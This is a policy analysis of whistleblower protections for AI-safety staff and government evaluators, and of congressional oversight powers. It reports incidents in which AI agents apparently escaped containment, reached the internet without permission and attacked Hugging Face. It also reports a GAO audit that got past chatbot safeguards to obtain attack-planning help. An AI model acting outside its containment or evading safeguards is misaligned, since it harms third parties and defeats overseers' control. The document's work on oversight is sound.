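The blogger thezvi accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have legal and practical reasons not to explain itself publicly. Those reasons are a weaker excuse for not telling the researchers, who say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Without one, their former colleagues can't know what to avoid, and Korbak says some are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns.

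### Whether the law would protect them

Rep. Greg Casar described the three as whistleblowers and said he would demand answers from OpenAI, according to Common Dreams. Their legal status as whistleblowers is much less clear, and none of them appears to have sued so far.

Korbak's messages to METR probably weren't protected disclosures under SB 53, and they wouldn't be under the two federal proposals or the EU directive either. METR isn't a public authority, and its staff aren't Korbak's superiors or colleagues. OpenAI had invited METR in and appointed Korbak to talk to it, but none of the four texts lists outside evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures.

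The researchers' internal warnings give them a better argument under SB 53. All three worked on safety, so they were probably covered employees, and a warning to a superior can qualify. It is less clear whether their warnings described a "specific and substantial" danger on a catastrophic scale. A general worry that future models will be harder to monitor may be too vague. A warning about agents that had already escaped and attacked another company would be more specific, even though nobody was hurt.

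They might also have reported a breach of SB 53 itself. An employee who told a superior that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack could be protected as long as the belief was reasonable, even if the state is right that OpenAI didn't have to report it.

If one of the researchers showed that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The researcher might not have to prove that OpenAI meant to punish them for the warning, because the Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) under a federal law with the same test. OpenAI would probably cite its rules on sensitive information, and a judge would consider whether it normally dismisses people for breaking them.

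If the disappearing messages are gone, OpenAI may struggle to prove that they contained secrets. But the judge could hold the deletion against the researchers if they already expected a legal dispute.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect Korbak and Balesni better than SB 53 does, because their complaint is roughly that OpenAI wasn't responding properly to a danger. Section 113 would help them only if a court read its cross-reference broadly, since making a model harder to monitor breaks no federal law. California law probably governs their contracts, in which case the EU directive wouldn't apply.

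Based on the public facts, Wang has the weakest case for protection. She had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development, but signing it probably doesn't count as disclosing information about a violation or a specific danger. She would have to show that she had also raised a protected concern inside OpenAI.

### Adding evaluators to the list

The lack of protection for talking to evaluators will soon matter at other companies, when the external auditors promised in President Trump's accord start work. Auditors depend on employees to tell them which tests went badly. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is hardly neutral, and OpenAI disputes this account. But any employee who reads about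 the case has reason to tell an auditor less.

Evaluators could leak valuable or dangerous information that employees share with them. Officials can face penalties for leaking company secrets, but an evaluator's staff may be bound only by contract and may later join a rival. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests a workable rule. Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories, such as model architectures, that it considers especially likely to leak. A law could protect employees who answer questions from an evaluator their company has appointed, unless the company has told them in writing that the subject is off limits. Employees could still raise excluded subjects with a regulator.

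Evaluators need protection too. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers that report a danger or help a government investigation. The federal bill covers individual contractors, but it's doubtful that an organization such as METR is a "covered individual". If METR told a regulator about a dangerous model and the developer cut off METR's access in response, METR might have no legal claim.

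### Leaks, ordinary disputes and rewards

Companies also worry about protecting too many of their staff. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that broad protection would let more people use it unfairly and that developers feared for their trade secrets. These concerns are a good reason not to protect every leak to a newspaper, but a poor reason to exclude contractors, who would report to the same officials as covered employees. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and directs the state to weigh trade secrets and security risks before passing the reports on.

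Someone facing dismissal for poor work could file a safety report to make the dismissal harder. The employer can respond with records that predate the report, and temporary orders under SB 53 don't stop the employer from punishing unrelated misconduct. But a company that had an honest reason and kept poor records could still lose, since clear and convincing evidence is a demanding standard.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company fired someone for raising a safety concern or for another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Without a law that protects her objection, nobody may ever have to check either account.

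Experience in other industries suggests that broader protection is workable. San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of safety hazards made before anyone gets hurt. Congress could copy that scope without inventing a new standard.

AIWI, a group that helps AI whistleblowers find lawyers, wants three additions to the federal bill. The first would ban agreements that discourage reports, as the SEC's rule does. The second would let judges act quickly when there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. The third would protect public disclosure if other reports have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. The third carries the most risk, because publishing how to bypass a model's safeguards could cause the harm that the whistleblower fears. Protecting disclosure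 of the danger's existence, but not of the technical details, would keep most of the benefit.

Another proposal is to reward whistleblowers financially. The SEC pays them 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act includes no similar reward. If California adopted the SEC's percentages, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from a single maximum fine under SB 53, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. Someone who reported a lawful danger would receive nothing, because there would be no fine to share. Legal 500 notes that the False Claims Act already rewards people who expose fraud against the government, which might include a developer lying about a model's safety to win a federal contract.

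### The federal bill's progress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Obernolte cosponsors the companion bill in the House. In June 2026 Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

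In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it, on its own or as part of the defense bill.

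## Whistleblower protection for government evaluators

Suppose an evaluator at CAISI finds that a new model can take control of a water plant's pumps. On orders from the White House, her director tells her to shelve the report, and the developer releases the model. By law, she has better protection than an engineer at an AI company. Federal law protects her for reporting serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law, and it lets her make many of these reports to anyone, including a journalist. But the bodies that enforce this protection have lost much of their independence since 2025.

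### What she would have to show

A federal evaluator's oldest right dates from 1912, when the Lloyd–La Follette Act barred officials from interfering with federal employees who give information to Congress. The act included no procedure for enforcing this right. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) notes that the executive branch has long claimed the power to control what ordinary staff tell Congress. In response, Congress's yearly spending laws forbid paying the salary of any official who blocks employees from communicating with Congress.

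The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened an earlier ban on retaliation and let employees bring their own cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member tribunal for federal workers. Managers may not punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement, gross waste, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

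The *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* added a clause on censorship, which it defines as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". According to the National Law Review, Congress acted partly because of Rick Piltz, who had resigned from the government's climate research program in protest at political censorship. Shelving the evaluator's report fits the definition, but to be protected she must also reasonably believe that the censorship is, or will cause, one of the kinds of wrongdoing in the 1989 law. Her belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reach the same conclusion, even if she turns out to be wrong.

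The clause adds less than it seems to. The Senate committee that wrote it accepted that the older law might already protect such disclosures (quoted in Cause of Action's *From MSPB Watch, an insight into the WPEA*).

Her most obvious argument is the danger to the public. The board considers how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. A finding that a released model can take over a common type of pump is much stronger on all three than a general warning that models are getting better at hacking. Causation may be harder to prove, because the government can reply that the danger comes from the model and not from the decision to withhold the report. She should be ready to name organizations that would have acted on the report, such as utilities that would have disconnected their pumps from the internet.

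She could also allege an abuse of authority if an official suppressed the report to help a favored company. Or she could allege gross mismanagement, which the board defines as creating a substantial risk of serious harm to an agency's ability to do its job. Officials would reply that whether to publish is a policy decision, and the law doesn't protect disagreement with policy alone. Fifteen employees of the Environmental Protection Agency may test that limit. *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter* (Mehta, 2026) reports that they filed complaints after the agency suspended them for signing a public "declaration of dissent".

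A violation of law would be the hardest to show, because no statute requires CAISI to publish its findings. The House Whistleblower Office's *Federal Scientist Whistleblowing* warns that reporting a breach of an agency's scientific-integrity policy doesn't automatically qualify either. If Congress set a publication deadline for CAISI, missing it would violate the law, and an evaluator could report that without having to argue that there was a danger.

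### Five places to take the finding

The table assumes she meets the test above. It covers only retaliation by her employer, because whistleblower law doesn't generally prevent a criminal prosecution.

| Recipient | Unclassified finding | Finding under a company's confidentiality agreement | Classified finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Protected | Probably protected, if the supervisor may see the information | Unclear, unless the agency head has designated the supervisor to receive such reports |
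| Inspector general | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Office of Special Counsel | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Member of Congress | Protected | Protected | Protected only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods |
| Journalist | Protected | Depends on whether a statute specifically bans the disclosure | Not protected |

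She would probably start with her supervisor. Courts once held that telling a wrongdoer about his own misconduct didn't count as a disclosure, but the 2012 act reversed this, so she can raise her objection, even orally, with the director who passed on the order. If he also tells her to delete the test transcripts, she can refuse, because the law protects employees who disobey an order to break the law.

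The Commerce Department's inspector general can receive the finding even if it is classified or contains a company's secrets. The inspector general can investigate officials across the department, as in the Hurricane Dorian case, but has no authority over the White House aide who gave the order.

The Office of Special Counsel is a separate agency that investigates retaliation and receives reports of wrongdoing. It has 45 days to decide whether her disclosure probably shows wrongdoing. If so, it sends the information to the head of her agency, who has 60 days to investigate and reply, or longer if the office agrees. In her case that would probably be the Commerce Secretary, who may have approved the order himself. The office must then review his reply and send it to the president and the relevant committees of Congress. The procedure's main advantage for her is that Congress would learn of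 the withheld report without her having to leak it. But it takes more than three months, and developers release new models faster than that.

A member of Congress could act sooner. A company's confidentiality agreement wouldn't remove an evaluator's protection for disclosures to Congress, because section 2302 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* excludes only certain classified information from that protection. The section also forbids agencies to enforce any nondisclosure agreement that stops employees from reporting wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or the Special Counsel.

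Protection for disclosing classified findings depends on which agency classified them. An evaluator could give a congressional committee a report classified by the Commerce Secretary, as long as it revealed no intelligence sources or methods, but this clause would not protect her if the NSA's director had classified it. The NSA has a leading role in the government's classified cyber tests, so many of the most serious findings could fall outside the clause.

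### The air marshal's leak

The law on whistleblowing to journalists comes mainly from the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned its air marshals of a plot to hijack passenger flights. Days later it cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. Robert MacLean, a marshal based there, asked a supervisor why and learned that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. The inspector general's office told him nothing could be done. He then told a reporter, and the agency reversed its decision within 24 hours of the story's publication. It fired him in 2006, after discovering he was the source.

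The whistleblower law doesn't protect public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law". The agency's regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure, but the Court held 7–2 that "law" here means a statute. Otherwise an agency could avoid the whistleblower law by prohibiting disclosures in its own regulations. The statute authorizing the regulations didn't prohibit his disclosure either, because it let the agency decide which disclosures to prohibit.

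A company's confidentiality agreement isn't a statute, but a statute may support it. If CAISI tested the model under a cooperative research agreement, federal law bans disclosing the company's own secrets but lets the agency choose whether to withhold the results of the joint work. Under the Court's reasoning, the evaluator would lose her protection if she gave a journalist the developer's description of its safeguards, but she might keep it if she shared CAISI's own test score. Sharing the score would still be a serious risk, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and a court might decide that the score reveals such information.

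Congress could easily remove even this limited protection. A court could well treat the confidentiality clause in the draft Great American AI Act as a specific statutory ban on disclosure. Lawmakers who revive the clause should add an exception for whistleblowers.

The president could also remove protection alone, because the whistleblower law doesn't cover public disclosure of information that an executive order specifically requires officials to keep secret for national defense or foreign affairs. The Court noted that such an order could have covered the air marshals' information. An order covering all frontier test results would be broader and easier to challenge, but it could deter an evaluator from speaking long before a judge ruled on it.

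### Evaluators at the NSA

If the evaluator worked at the NSA instead, the 1989 act wouldn't cover her, because Congress excluded the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service (2019) traces the first specific protections for intelligence employees to a 2012 presidential directive, which Congress later put into statute. These employees can't take a retaliation case to the board and have to rely mainly on their own agencies and on inspectors general.

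An NSA evaluator can reach Congress by reporting an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. But an urgent concern must relate to an intelligence activity, and officials could argue that testing a commercial AI model isn't one. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence initially withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, after Justice Department lawyers concluded that it wasn't an urgent concern. Congress could avoid this dispute by expressly including AI evaluations in the definition.

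### How well the protection works

If CAISI dismissed the evaluator, she would first complain to the Office of Special Counsel. She could go to the board if the office closed her case or took more than 120 days. The burden of proof would be the same as under California's SB 53, with CAISI as the employer.

Few whistleblowers who appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board get a ruling on the merits. The Board's regional judges disposed of 512 whistleblower appeals in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). The judges dismissed 330 (64 per cent), and the parties settled 88 (17 per cent). Only 94 ended in a ruling on the merits, and the report doesn't break those down by who won. Across all cases except retirement disputes, the judges reversed the agency about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for those 94 rulings, about nine of the 512 whistleblowers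 won outright, or just under 2 per cent. This is a rough estimate, and some settlements were surely worth having. But the estimated success rate is no better than the one in Colapinto's *Federal Employees Have Less than 2% Chance of Success Before MSPB Judges* (2010), which predates the 2012 reforms.

An employee who loses before one of these judges can ask the board itself to review the decision, but the board often hasn't had the two members it needs to rule. It had one member or none from 2017 to 2022, and the resulting backlog of 3,800 cases lasted until autumn 2024. Government Executive (2025) reports that the board fell to one member again after President Trump fired Cathy Harris and another member retired. A new member restored the quorum in October 2025, bringing the board to just two members. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that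 in about 40 per cent of appeals from the judges' decisions, one of the two had stepped aside, so the board couldn't rule. When that happens, the judge's decision normally stands.

The law allows the president to remove members of the Merit Systems Protection Board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Bednar (2026), in *The Merit Systems Protection Board's Independence Is Dead*, describes the board as a shell of its former self. The Justice Department fired Liz Oyer as pardon attorney after she refused to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's gun rights. She called the board "a dead end" and sued for reinstatement (Wagner 2026, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB 'a dead end,' sues for reinstatement*).

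The Special Counsel had the same legal protection against dismissal. Trump fired Hampton Dellinger from the post in February 2025. A judge reinstated him, but he dropped his case in March after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. The Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* names Jamieson Greer as acting special counsel. Greer is also the US Trade Representative, so an evaluator who accused the White House of suppressing her report would be asking a member of Trump's cabinet to investigate.

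The office denies that it has stopped working. Charles Baldis, who signed that report on Greer's behalf, claims that the agency's fiscal 2026 results are among the strongest in its history (Baldis, *OSC delivered record results for federal employees in fiscal 2026*). That may be true of ordinary cases, but strong overall results wouldn't show how the office handles complaints against the White House.

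President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued. The law still protects an evaluator who gives a classified finding to an inspector general, but she has more reason to doubt that he will pursue it against a president who can dismiss him.

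### Policy jobs and new employees

A rule that took effect on 9 March 2026 lets the administration move about 50,000 civil servants into a category called Schedule Policy/Career and dismiss them at will. Their whistleblower complaints go to their own agency instead of the Office of Special Counsel. The National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) criticizes this change because the agency's top lawyer may be a political appointee.

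The category is for jobs that influence policy. It shouldn't cover an engineer who only runs tests, but it might cover a manager who decides what CAISI publishes or an evaluator who also advises the White House. The rule could therefore weaken protection most for the people best placed to resist an order to suppress a report.

The evaluator's other routes of appeal may be narrower too. Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*, describes new rules that move several types of appeal from the board to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The evaluator's right to bring a whistleblower case to the board comes from statute, so a rule can't remove it. But if CAISI dismissed her in a round of layoffs, she might have to challenge the layoff itself before OPM, whose head answers to the president.

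CAISI could retaliate against an evaluator by revoking the security clearance she would need for classified tests. Under *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Merit Systems Protection Board can't review whether a revocation was justified. A separate law bans retaliatory revocations, but she would have to pursue her complaint mainly through her agency and inspectors general.

New employees seem to be at particular risk. GAO estimated that in fiscal 2018, at least 10.1 per cent of probationary employees who filed whistleblower complaints lost their jobs, compared with 1.1 per cent of all probationary employees. Some probably filed because they already expected to be dismissed, so retaliation doesn't explain the whole gap. CAISI staff still have reason to be careful. The two former officials who told AP about its informal reports to the White House stayed anonymous to avoid repercussions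 for current staff.

### Contractors

A different law covers evaluators who work for government contractors. It protects them if they report a serious danger, or wrongdoing connected with a federal contract, to a recipient listed in the law. The list includes inspectors general and members of Congress but not journalists.

Senator Gary Peters told the Senate in April 2026 that loopholes had let federal officials retaliate against whistleblowers at contractors with "absolutely no accountability" (Congressional Record 2026). For example, a CAISI official might ask a testing firm to remove an employee who had complained to Congress. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which the Senate passed on 21 May 2026, would make clear that officials have no authority to request a reprisal. It would also let the agency head, after an inspector general's report, propose disciplining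 an official who requested one. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would protect employees who refuse to break the law and prevent contracts from waiving employees' rights.

The bill would protect contractors as well as their employees. If CAISI paid a firm to test a model and the government dropped the firm for telling Congress about a suppressed result, the firm would have its own claim. An unpaid partner might not, since the bill covers only contractors, grantees and people who work for them.

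The bill could also help engineers at AI companies that sell to the government. Its clause on public danger doesn't mention a contract, so an engineer could argue that it protects her if she tells Congress about a dangerous model, even if the model's release was legal. The company would reply that the danger must relate to its government work. The bill doesn't appear to have become law, although a House committee unanimously approved a companion version. If the House doesn't pass it by early January, it will lapse.

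## What Congress can compel from agencies and companies

When an evaluator or engineer takes a safety finding to Congress, lawmakers have to obtain the rest of the evidence. An individual member can request it but can't compel anyone to provide it. Committees can subpoena it, but none appears to have done so over an AI safety finding in 2026. Lawmakers of both parties sent letters instead, and most recipients don't seem to have answered.

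### From a letter to a contempt vote

The table runs roughly from the weakest tool to the strongest.

| Tool | Who can use it | How long it takes | How people resist it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Days to send; nobody has to answer | Ignore it, or point to what is already public |
| Hearing | A committee or subcommittee chair | Weeks | Decline the invitation, or answer vaguely |
| Reporting requirement | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber without him | Months or years to pass, then whatever date the law sets | Report late, or say little |
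| GAO inquiry | In practice, committees and their senior members from either party | Often about a year | Agencies delay; companies can refuse access |
| Inspector general's inquiry | Any member can ask, but the inspector general usually decides | Months to years | Agencies dispute the findings; the president can dismiss the inspector general |
| Condition on funding | Both chambers and the president, as above | Usually once a year | Veto it, or do without the money |
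| Subpoena | A committee, or often its chair alone | Weeks if the recipient complies, years if not | Claim a privilege, negotiate, or wait |
| Contempt | A whole chamber | Months to years | Fight in court, or rely on the Justice Department not to prosecute |

A company takes little legal risk even if it gives a misleading answer to a letter from a group of individual members of Congress. The federal ban on lying to Congress covers committee investigations, so it probably doesn't apply to such a reply.

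Members of the minority party have a stronger option against agencies. Under a 1928 law, an agency "shall" provide information requested by any seven members of the House Oversight Committee or any five members of its Senate counterpart. In 2020 a federal appeals court let members sue under this law, but the Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2023 after they dropped their case.

The minority can also request investigations from GAO, Congress's audit office. Democratic Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to examine how AI could help terrorists. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026. Investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and obtained usable information for an attack from each within 12 hours. GAO withheld its prompts. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms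 Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO also accepted Anthropic's point that the audit included too few trials to compare the platforms.

GAO could test these chatbots without the companies' help because anyone can use them. It couldn't have tested an unreleased model this way because it has no general power to demand access from private companies. An inspector general can subpoena a company's documents, so if the Commerce Department's inspector general reviewed why CAISI stopped publishing, the review could include demanding developers' copies of their correspondence with CAISI.

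Congress can also hold back an agency's money. The 2026 defense act withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. A similar clause could hold back part of the Commerce Secretary's office budget until he delivered CAISI's unpublished evaluations. Withholding money would have little effect on an AI company that doesn't sell to the government.

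### Legislative purpose and executive privilege

The Constitution doesn't mention a power to investigate, but the Supreme Court recognized one in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The Senate was examining whether former Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute corruption. His brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, ignored two subpoenas, and the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The Court held that Congress can force private citizens to provide information it needs to legislate. The Senate didn't need a bill in mind, as long as it could legislate on the subject. The Senate won the case almost three years after issuing the subpoenas.

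A committee investigating AI safety should pass this test easily because so many bills are pending. Committees usually state the connection to legislation in writing anyway. In May, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about conflicts of interest and wrote that the results would "inform potential legislative actions". A committee can't run a criminal investigation or expose someone's private affairs just to embarrass them.

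The Court was stricter in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), after three House committees subpoenaed President Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. It told judges to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how well Congress had explained its purpose, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. The House Oversight Committee issued its subpoena in April 2019 but did not reach a settlement to obtain records until September 2022, 20 months after Trump left office.

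*Mazars* concerned a president's personal papers, so its test probably wouldn't apply to a subpoena for CAISI's evaluations. The Commerce Department could instead claim executive privilege, which lets the executive branch keep some of its communications secret. The privilege is strongest for conversations with the president and his close advisers, is weaker for discussions within an agency, and doesn't fit test scores well. A committee would therefore have a better chance of getting an evaluation the White House had suppressed than the messages in which officials decided to suppress it.

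The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions don't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. However, the executive branch interprets this as a right of committees, not of individual members.

### When the Justice Department won't prosecute

Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime that carries up to a year in jail. The House or Senate votes to hold the person in contempt and refers the case to a federal prosecutor, who works for the Justice Department and ultimately for the president.

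In June 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about Fast and Furious, a botched operation against gun traffickers. President Obama had claimed executive privilege, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute Holder. The House sued, and in January 2016, more than four years after the subpoena, a judge ordered the department to release many of the documents. On that timetable, a committee that subpoenaed a CAISI evaluation in early 2027 would receive it in 2031.

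Prosecutors have been tougher on people from the other party. Under President Biden, the Justice Department prosecuted two Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, for defying the House committee that investigated the 6 January attack on the Capitol. Each served four months in prison. But the department declined to prosecute two other Trump advisers, Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino, whom the House had also held in contempt.

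A chamber can in theory jail someone itself. The Senate last did so in the 1930s, when it sentenced the aviation lawyer William MacCracken to ten days for letting clients remove subpoenaed papers from his office. One client had torn his up. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld the Senate's power to punish MacCracken. It's hard to imagine a chamber reviving the practice against a cabinet secretary, because its officers would have to confront the secretary's security detail.

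### Why companies have fewer excuses

A company can't claim executive privilege for its own test results. It also can't withhold its records on the ground that they would incriminate it, although its executives can refuse to testify against themselves.

The Senate also has a faster way to enforce subpoenas against companies. A federal statute lets it ask a court to order compliance, but excludes federal officials acting in their official capacity. The Senate used the statute against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising site. In October 2015, a subcommittee subpoenaed records on how the site screened ads for child sex trafficking, and Ferrer refused, citing the First Amendment. The Senate voted 96–0 to sue in March 2016 and won in August. In January 2017, 15 months after the subpoena, the subcommittee reported that Backpage had been deleting words that pointed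 to trafficking from ads and then publishing the edited versions.

No statute entitles a company to refuse a committee's subpoena because the answer contains a trade secret, and the chair decides whether to accept that objection. Courts have also let agencies give companies' trade secrets to committees. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits if they reveal a secret in a hearing or an official report. In practice, committees often agree to read sensitive documents in private. This suits AI well, because a committee that wants to know whether a model can help make a pathogen needs the test results and the internal memos about them, but not the weights or the prompts that got around the safeguards.

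Attorney–client privilege is a better defense. Committees have traditionally insisted that they needn't honor it, but the Court wrote in *Mazars* that subpoena recipients have long been understood to keep the privilege. A developer might therefore have its lawyers commission a risky test and then claim that the results are legal advice. Courts usually protect what a client and lawyer tell each other but not the underlying facts, so Congress should still be able to get the test scores.

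A committee can also bypass the company by subpoenaing an outside evaluator's notes or a former employee's testimony. A private confidentiality agreement does not excuse defying the subpoena. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October could describe under subpoena what they had warned about.

Companies may also hold documents that the government refuses to release. A committee could, for example, subpoena developers' copies of the secret framework for early access to frontier models. The government might sue to block the subpoena, as it did in 1976 when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for FBI letters requesting wiretaps. The appeals court pushed both sides toward a compromise instead of ruling for either.

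### The tobacco papers

On 14 April 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Three weeks later, *The New York Times* reported on leaked papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. A paralegal had copied about 4,000 pages, including a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer called nicotine addictive. The company tried to force two congressmen to return their copies, but the courts refused to order it.

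The subcommittee, chaired by Democrat Henry Waxman, also obtained testimony that a confidentiality agreement had blocked. Victor DeNoble, a former Philip Morris scientist, had found in the early 1980s that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company stopped him from publishing and closed his laboratory. At the April hearing, members pressed Philip Morris's chief executive to release DeNoble from his agreement, and DeNoble testified two weeks later. The chief executive could have refused a letter much more easily than a request made in front of television cameras.

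Republicans won the House that November. Thomas Bliley, whose Virginia district included a large Philip Morris plant, took over the full committee and ended the investigation. But in early 1998 Bliley subpoenaed about 39,000 documents that several companies had been withholding as privileged in a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota. He put them online in April.

The leaked papers came almost entirely from one company, which could say that a thief had chosen them. The subpoenas also produced documents from its competitors, and nobody could dispute that the documents were genuine because the companies had handed them over. Congress deserves only part of the credit, because a Minnesota judge had already rejected the companies' privilege claims, and the state's lawsuit produced millions of other pages.

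### The letters of 2026

The known replies to the main AI safety letters of 2026 are few. Officials may have answered some of them privately.

| Sender and date | Recipient | Reply due | Known reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Ted Budd (Republican), released 30 June | Two White House officials | No date | None |
| Five Democratic senators, 3 August | Six senior officials | 30 days after receipt | None |
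| Sen. Jim Banks (Republican), 5 August | Treasury Secretary | Staff briefing within 60 days | None |
| Rep. Greg Casar and other House Democrats, 10 August | OpenAI | 24 August | Partial, on 31 August |
| Casar and other House Democrats, 10 August | Anthropic | 24 August | Partial, by 2 September |
| Rep. Ro Khanna (Democrat), 13 August | Commerce Secretary | 1 September | None |
| Sen. Josh Hawley (Republican), 10 September | OpenAI | 1 October | Only a public statement |
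| Casar and 19 other House Democrats, 29 October | OpenAI | 13 November | None |

Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House officials who had reportedly been helping to manage CAISI. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces his request that they let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". By November CAISI still hadn't resumed publishing its own research.

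Khanna was blunter, asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the removal of CAISI's directors, the deletion of its testing announcement and the halt to its reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). In the letter from the Office of Senator Schiff, the five senators asked about the government's secretive reviews of models and requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. This was a sensible way to stop officials from withholding the whole answer because part of it was classified. The senators also asked how companies could rebut the government's evidence and whether outside experts could help design the tests.

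In a letter his office released in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), Sen. Jim Banks asked what the government most needs to know about models that companies use only internally. A Democrat could have asked the same questions, except for some about negotiating with China.

OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to Rep. Greg Casar, but their answers were incomplete. OpenAI answered his August letter a week late and relied largely on material that was already public. In his response, Casar (2026) lists what the company left out, including the agents' logs, how often its models had reached the internet without permission, and whether it had told any government agency about the Hugging Face attack. He also objects that the outside investigators got only six days of supervised access and couldn't look at anything before 26 June or after 13 July. Anthropic also withheld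 its logs and didn't say how often its internal models had acted outside their containers in the past year, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

The October letter asks what the three dismissed researchers shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The letter shows that OpenAI's August reply omitted these warnings, which the lawmakers learned of from *The New York Times*. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Rep. Lori Trahan had already asked OpenAI how it treats whistleblowers, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam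 Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024).

Hawley had more power than Casar because he chairs a Senate subcommittee. He asked OpenAI 16 questions and requested its records on rogue AI activity (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). A company spokesman replied publicly that OpenAI had already published a detailed report (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). At Hawley's 30 September hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and safeguards. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026).

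State subpoenas got somewhat further. California's Attorney General announced one on 30 September (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), and by mid-November OpenAI had told his office of the 80-odd incidents cited in the state's lawsuit. Casar had asked for much the same figure in August and had not received it. It isn't clear, though, that the subpoena led to OpenAI's disclosure. A subpoena can also be almost as easy to resist as a letter if nobody goes to court to enforce it. California says it received only part of what it subpoenaed, and Alabama made the same complaint in September, according to Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*.

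### What changes in January 2027

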